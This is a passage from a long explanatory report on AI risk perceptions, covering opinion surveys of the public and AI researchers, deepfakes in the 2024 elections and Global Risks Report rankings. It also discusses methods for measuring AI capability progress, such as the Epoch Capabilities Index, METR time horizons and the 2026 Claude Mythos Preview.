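Grace and colleagues suggest that people considered more extreme outcomes less likely. This might explain why Gallup's figure is the highest, but not why "mass unemployment" worried more people than the milder "replacement of jobs". About a third of the Harris respondents had tried AI, and they were generally less concerned than the rest. They may have found it less impressive than they had heard, or people already relaxed about AI may have been more willing to try it.

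These polls can't show whether fear of extinction grew after ChatGPT's release, because none repeats a question asked before then. Pew Research Center's question about whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI is more useful for that purpose because it dates from 2021.

### What AI researchers feared

Researchers answered nearly the same survey questions before and after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It offered each $50 to complete a survey, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the results in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

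Of these researchers, 1,345 rated how much concern, from none to extreme, each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows eight of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Rank by extreme concern | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 1 | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 2 | 79% |
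| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 3 | 73% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 5 | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 4 | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 9 | 47% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 7 | At least 33% |
| Powerful AI with the wrong goals reduces people's role in decisions | 10 | At least 33% |

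The other three scenarios were biased AI (6th by extreme concern), less contact between people (8th) and a loss of meaning in people's lives (11th). Nearly three-quarters of the researchers worried about engineered viruses, 13 points fewer than worried about deepfakes. Fewer worried about loss of control. A majority worried about only six of the eleven scenarios, including the first five in the table, so at most one of the two loss-of-control scenarios could have been among them.

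As Grace and colleagues point out, people may call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. By late 2023 deepfakes already existed, but powerful AI had not caused a catastrophe. The 2018 survey of Americans had the same ambiguity.

Most of the researchers nonetheless thought that AI might end in disaster. Each saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

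| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median probability | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second answer should be no higher than the first, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. But its mean is 3.2 points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. These numbers are good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large it is.

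Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. This may well inflate the answers. Another worry is that people with strong views about AI were more likely to take part, but the invitations described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts complains that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound its methods are.

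Comparing the answers with those from 2022 avoids some of the problem, because most of the wording stayed the same:

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2047 |
| Mean probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean probability that loss of control causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% |
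| Mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 68% | 70% |

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected powerful machines 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey, after moving the date by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Their estimates of the danger hardly changed, and one fell. The 2022 survey had only 149 and 162 answers to the two extinction questions, and it drew on two conferences, while the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues. But the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full group.

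For researchers, the main change in concern came before ChatGPT. Support for giving safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. Researchers also became more worried about Russell's argument, summarised in the survey as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Between 2016 and 2023, the share who ranked this among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 13%, and the share who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems rose from 8% to about 31%. But they had not come to expect a sudden takeoff. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median researcher still gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

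The press sometimes presented older opinions as a reaction to the new models. In April 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that 58% of "Stanford researchers" considered AGI an important concern. The figure seems to come from a survey of language technology researchers that Stanford had summarised in its annual report on AI. The survey took place in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

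### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers answered the pause letter within days. They argued that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing through worker exploitation, data theft and synthetic media. At the time of the Bletchley summit, US Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfake photographs. Scientific American describes the broader criticism that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios draws discussion, research and regulation away from problems such as discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

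The charge depends on attention being limited, so that more fear of one risk means less fear of others. This is plausible for a newspaper's front page or a minister's diary. It is less obvious for the public, since someone who reads about extinction may become more uneasy about AI in general.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines were assigned at random, so differences between the groups could be attributed to them.

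The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Overall, participants worried much more about those harms than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments had so many participants that they would probably have detected a fall of a few percentage points. But they measured people's concern soon after they read a few headlines, and the questions let them be concerned about everything at once. The experiments could not show the effect of years of such coverage, or whether a parliament with time for one AI law would choose the wrong one. The result counts against the claim that fear of extinction displaces other fears in people's minds, but testing the claim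 about research funds and legislation requires evidence from budgets and laws.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of advocacy groups, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and see little connection with their own lives. They argue that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the public can accept that AI might cause extinction and still do little about it.

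### The deepfake elections that did not happen

The older fear, that AI would spread false information, peaked as 2024 approached, a year when countries with about half the world's population were due to vote. In October 2023 a survey by the University of Chicago and AP-NORC found that 58% of 1,017 American adults expected AI to increase the spread of false information in the coming presential election. There had already been an example in Slovakia, where, two days before the September election, a recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

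Researchers who looked for such fakes found far fewer than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, examined 112 national elections held since January 2023 and in May 2024 reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, or 17%. It found no clear sign that the interference had changed any result. Meta reported that in the major elections of 2024, AI-made content about politics and social issues accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Meta had an obvious interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure excludes anything its fact-checkers missed.

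Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied 78 uses of AI in the elections of 2024. Half, such as a candidate's use of AI to translate a speech, were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator or mislabelling an old video. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than the cost of making it. This is a good argument against the prediction in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that cheaper production would transform political deception, at least for the technology and elections of 2024.

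No study can observe how the same election would have gone without AI, and fakes sent through private messages leave few traces. Counts of fakes also miss another danger that University College London's panel had identified, that people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was made with AI. There is strong evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but much weaker evidence that they did no harm to public trust. These findings also have little bearing on fraud, because a criminal needs to fool only one person.

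### Misinformation and AI in the Global Risks Reports

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, surveys specialists and decision-makers about global risks each autumn and publishes the results in January. Respondents rate the severity of more than 30 risks over the next two years and the next ten. Misinformation was not among the top ten two-year risks in the 2023 report, but it ranked first in the 2024 report.

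| Report | Misinformation, two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | Misinformation, ten years | Adverse outcomes of AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| 2025 | 1 | 31 | 5 | 6 |
| 2026 | 2 | 30 | 4 | 5 |

The rankings are only a rough guide to how people compared fakes with large-scale harm, because "adverse outcomes of AI" covers more than catastrophe and much misinformation has nothing to do with AI. AI's ranking also depends heavily on the period considered. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it rises from 30th over two years to 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The report suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as still distant, or as part of other risks such as war and misinformation.

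Economic conflict between states, not AI, overtook misinformation in the 2026 two-year ranking. In the ten-year ranking, misinformation and AI each rose one place. This doesn't prove that respondents had become more worried about either, because natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th, which was enough to lift both.

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 report, the ranking of AI risk depended on the type of question. Adverse outcomes of AI came 8th when respondents chose the single risk most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, although only 4% chose AI. The same people ranked them 30th by severity over two years. A small group with a strong fear can lift a risk into the top ten when everyone has one choice, but has much less influence on an average rating.

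## Reasoning models and the tests for faster progress, 2024 to early 2026

In 2024, AI developers were changing how they trained their strongest models. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. People had been asking models to work step by step since 2022, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers could also get better results by letting a model work longer on each question.

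Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning model" is not a perfectly well-defined category. Within a few months, developers began using more computation for each answer, doing more reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

The first reasoning model looked like a modest advance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o1-preview 135.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the smaller o1-mini 136.4, compared with 132.3 for the previous best model. METR put o1-preview's time horizon at 22 minutes. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. Larger gains came with the full o1 in December 2024 (142.3 points and 39 minutes) and o3 in April 2025 (146.8 points and 91 minutes).

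### Why a single benchmark could not settle the matter

Scores on individual benchmarks rose much more sharply. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software. GPQA had existed only since late 2023, so its gain could not be compared with an earlier year's. Given only a description of a fault, models could name the faulty file far more often for software in SWE-bench than for other software, which suggests that they had memorised some of the software in the benchmark.

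Even an old benchmark with perfectly secret questions would have been hard to interpret. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relationship between a model's ability and its score with a logistic curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the slope, which says how sharply scores respond to ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose the slope is 1 and a new model is three units more able than the last one:

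| Benchmark | Old model's ability minus difficulty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −3 | 5% | 50% |
| Middling | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Saturated | 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

The same improvement looks like a breakthrough on the hard test and like stagnation on the saturated one.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the three-unit gain in each row would take more than five years. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a gain of 0.6 units would produce the same scores, and that would take about 13 months. Someone with results from only one benchmark doesn't know its slope, and so can't tell whether the models improved quickly or the benchmark has a steep slope.

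### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues got around this by estimating all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the values that best reproduced those scores. Only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the scores, so they anchored the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

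This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scored 90% on an easy test and model B scored 30% on a hard one. A third model took both, scoring 60% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts A about 1.8 units above the third model and B about 1.35 units above it. A is therefore more capable than B by roughly 0.45 units. With dozens of benchmarks and many overlapping models, the comparison depends less on any one model's scores.

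The method comes from item response theory, which normally uses students' answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores instead, because results for each question often aren't available. One drawback is that a benchmark counts twice if someone reports its two halves separately.

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so a steady trend in the results can't come from an assumption that progress is steady. Epoch AI's ECI applies the same method to continually updated data and sets the scale so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

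A single number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies had inflated the scale by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't. That difference equals about ten or eleven weeks of progress and could be due to chance.

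### The time horizon

METR uses nearly the same curve, with human working time in place of benchmark difficulty. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

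Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Recent models have shallower slopes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but little more than one hour at 80%.

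People often misread these figures. The hours measure how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish in minutes. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the researchers who developed the measure, stresses that the horizon isn't how long an AI can work on its own.

The estimates are also rough. METR's confidence intervals often reach from half the estimate to twice the estimate, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. Better results on short tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more successes on very long tasks, where METR has little data to correct it.

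The two measures nonetheless agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Under that relationship, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

### How much data it takes to detect a doubling

Ho and colleagues then tested how soon their method would detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. They ran simulations in which they set the true rate themselves. In a typical simulation, models' abilities rose at a constant rate until a chosen date and at twice that rate afterwards, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the original rate. The researchers scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added noise. They then estimated the abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the best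 models, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. They counted an acceleration as detected if this ratio passed a set threshold.

The method detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was realistic and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration took nearly as long to detect as a doubling.

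The method also raised many false alarms. In simulated worlds where progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones over 100 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence then has to confirm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's shorter account of the same work, also notes that the simulated changes of pace were instantaneous, whereas real ones might be more gradual.

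On real data, progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The ratio of the two slopes was just under the researchers' threshold of 2. In a later analysis of the ECI, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the change to 8 April 2024 and found that progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15, a ratio of 1.85 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1).

Oddly, the bend came five months before the first reasoning model, probably because of the method. A line with one bend can't jump, so if scores stepped up in September 2024 and then rose faster, the best-fitting bend would come before the step. With Epoch AI's two slopes, a 3-point step in September would put the bend in April, and the first o1 models scored 3 to 4 points above the previous best. But the steeper trend may have started before reasoning models, since Todd notes that people were saying at the time that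 ordinary training had hit a wall.

### Epoch AI's test of April 2026

A line with a bend has more adjustable parts than a straight line and will nearly always fit old data better. A fairer comparison is to see which curve better predicts results it hasn't seen. For its test of April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves in this way:

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate of progress never changes |
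| Two separate lines | Reasoning and other models each progress steadily, from different levels and at different rates |
| Line with at most one bend | The rate may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
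| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite on some finite date |

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. Acceleration in the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon itself is growing faster than exponentially.

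For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting later ones. They then added the next result, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the end of the series. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. To test whether the outcome depended on one unusual model, they also left out each result in turn and checked whether a different curve performed best.

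Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models made the best predictions overall. Reasoning models showed both a discontinuity, starting above the earlier trend, and an acceleration, improving two to three times as fast as other models. A step of 3 ECI points equals about four months of progress at the old rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

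A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in their reinforcement learning. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed one.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies have focused on both, and a computer can easily check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This matters for public claims about AI in general, because most requests to chatbots don't have answers that a computer can easily check. Epoch AI also found that, on individual measures, several other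 accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so its test gives good evidence of a speed-up but can't determine the exact rate.

### How the starting date changes the answer

The growth of METR's time horizon can be summarized by the number of days it takes to double. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, gives three doubling times, depending on the first model included. The right-hand column of the table applies each one to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had just measured at 320 minutes.

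| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

All three rates describe the same history, but the forecasts based on them differ by a factor of almost five. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so two of the three outcomes would be too long for its tasks to measure.

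An acceleration would make the doubling time shrink as the starting date moves forward, but an analyst might also find this pattern by trying several starting dates and preferring the most striking result. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the case for faster progress since 2024 originally rested on six data points. Newer data support it, but estimates from short windows are still fragile. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, and METR gives no interval for models since 2024.

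The choice of tasks matters about as much. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old suite and 131 with the new one. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper for the same models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the new suite's 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy for shorter periods.

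Early results from 2026 favoured the faster rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee calculated that the 2019 to 2025 pace would lead to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and wrote that forecasts from a month earlier already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than three months after Opus 4.5 came out, an increase that would have taken more than seven months at the slowest of METR's three rates. But its horizon was only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public, so one model isn't enough to settle which rate is right.

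The speed-up may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computation. A company can increase its spending on something tenfold fairly easily when it takes up 1% of the budget, but cannot once it takes up 30%.

### The argument that progress was levelling off

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

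horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The horizon can never exceed the ceiling γ, and it grows fastest at half of γ. In the fit, it reached that halfway point on 6 June 2025. METR's leading results near that date were 91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

The S-curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a ten-minute miss counted the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a 160-minute horizon. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives proportional errors equal weight. Analysts who care about the last few models will prefer the S-curve, but those who care about the whole history may not. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves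 only on the data used to fit them.

Later results count strongly against this simple S-curve. Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks, though the confidence interval started at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling implied by the curve. The new tasks may explain part of the gap, since they raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If they raised the ceiling by the same percentage, it would be about five hours, and Opus 4.6 would still exceed it even with METR's public tasks excluded.

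Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon depends on two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve. Base ability, which comes mainly from larger models and more data, passed its period of fastest growth in November 2024, and reasoning ability was expected to do so in June 2026. A proof for a simplified version shows that when several such curves follow one another at regular intervals, their product can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. An exponential record would then be a series of separate breakthroughs and would end if they stopped.

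This model gives almost the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so no earlier result could show which was right. Opus 4.6 was above both forecasts. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, they would have reached only about four hours by February 2026. Epoch AI's test doesn't show which forecast is right either, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Two of the curves could have shown a slowdown in the later models and instead showed a speedup, but progress can speed up for two years and still level off afterwards. Ge and colleagues also call continued exponential growth plausible. Their main point, that the data of early 2026 couldn't rule out a coming plateau, still holds even though their simpler curve failed.

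### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5

Public reactions in 2025 had little to do with these trend lines. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, and within a week the company's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

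R1 was slightly behind the frontier on both measures, so it would not appear on a chart of only the best models. Epoch AI gives it 139.3 points on the ECI, compared with 142.3 for o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. At the rate scores were then rising, that put DeepSeek about three months behind. METR estimated R1's time horizon at 27 minutes, compared with 39 for o1 and 30 for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

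The shock makes more sense when R1 is compared with other models that anyone could download. The best earlier one in Epoch AI's data had scored 130.8, which is 8.5 points lower than R1. That gap is worth more than six months of progress even at the faster rate, though it is probably exaggerated because the data leave out the first version of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took only about a fifth as much computation to train as GPT-4, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. But training had already been getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. People were surprised by who could build a model like R1 and what it would cost, and many took it for a jump in what AI could do.

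Critics saw the launch of GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was stalling. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a successor to GPT-4. Many users found it colder than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

GPT-5 showed no sign of a stall on either ECI or METR's time horizons. Its ECI score of 150 was the highest of any model so far, though only 1.3 points above o3-pro from June. It was 3.2 points above o3 from April, while a rate of 15 points a year would have given a gain of nearly 5. The shortfall is equal to about five or six weeks of progress and is well within the uncertainty of the scores. On METR's old tasks, the horizon rose from 91 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5 in 113 days, a doubling every 192 days, which is almost exactly the long-run pace.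 On the new tasks it rose from 121 minutes to 214, a doubling every 137 days. At the 89-day pace of the period since 2024, it would have reached about 290 minutes, so people who expected that pace had some reason to be disappointed.

The ECI score is for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and most ChatGPT users probably got quicker, weaker answers. The name also invited a misleading comparison with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. People remembered that jump as huge, but it was about 7 points on the ECI, though scores for models that old are very uncertain. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but 21 of those points had already come with o1 and o3.

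## Whether the models of 2026 broke the trend

On 7 April 2026, eight months after the disappointment over GPT-5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which persuaded many people that AI had leapt ahead. Almost nobody could try the model, because Anthropic said it would not offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

### What Anthropic claimed and how people reacted

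AI companies report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then, which was only two months old. Its strongest claims were about cybersecurity. With very little human guidance, Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases it had produced working attacks that exploited them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert more than ten hours.

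Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on dangerous capabilities, did not require it to hold the model back. Under that policy Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons and from models that act against their developers' wishes, and it rated these risks low or very low. People who heard only that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release could easily have assumed that the company feared something much worse than hacking.

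The press soon began judging publicly available models against Mythos Preview. On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat the best public models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks, but its headline focused on the gap with Mythos Preview. Some descriptions of Mythos Preview went well beyond Anthropic's own. *How good is Mythos?* quotes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which called it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

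The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the simulated attack, was more careful. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems any better than earlier tools. It had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lack of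 a catastrophe is weaker evidence than the curl result, because a few weeks is too short a time to show much about what attackers will eventually do.

OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 because it predicted that the model could be used for fake news and spam, whereas Anthropic already had working attacks on real software. OpenAI also eventually published GPT-2 itself, which it could never take back, while Anthropic only sells access to its models and can still monitor and block users. That may be partly why Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI had. Within two months, it offered the public a model slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. This was Claude Mythos 5, released with safeguards in June 2026 under the name Claude Fable 5.

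### A bend in Anthropic's trend line

Anthropic also claimed that its progress had sped up, and published a measurement from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to support the claim. This version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

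The researchers looked only at Anthropic models that had beaten all their predecessors, and used each one's best score. They picked a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and calculated the slope ratio. They did this three times, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. These are the breaks that gave the lowest and highest figures:

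| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio of 4.3 is based on only two months. If Mythos Preview's score were wrong by 3 points, the slope over those two months would be wrong by about 18 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope. The lower figure covers four and a half months, so it is less sensitive to such an error, though it still depends heavily on a single model.

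An error of 3 points is quite possible, because most of the tests in the AECI are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and found large error bars for Mythos Preview. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another equally reasonable selection could make the model look better or worse.

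Any new model might also look like a break in the trend when it first appears. To check this, Anthropic ran what it calls a walk-forward analysis. For each earlier release, it recalculated every score using only the data available at the time and looked at whether that model had also seemed to bend the trend line. It then repeated the analysis without certain families of tests and groups of models. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably between versions of the analysis.

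The distance between a model and the old trend is easier to interpret than a slope ratio. Anthropic later fitted one line to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, which had improved by 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it:

months ahead = 12 × 5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 5

Anthropic would have expected such a score in September 2026 but had it in April. This describes the same data much less dramatically. One result also could not show whether the pace of progress had changed.

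Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only 1 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead, so Anthropic's progress as a whole had not sped up. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's system card, takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was a larger model and could make use of its extra size. That seems likely, since a company that starts selling a bigger class of model gets a gain it can't repeat every few months, while its smaller models can keep improving at the old rate.

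### Whether AI had sped up its own development

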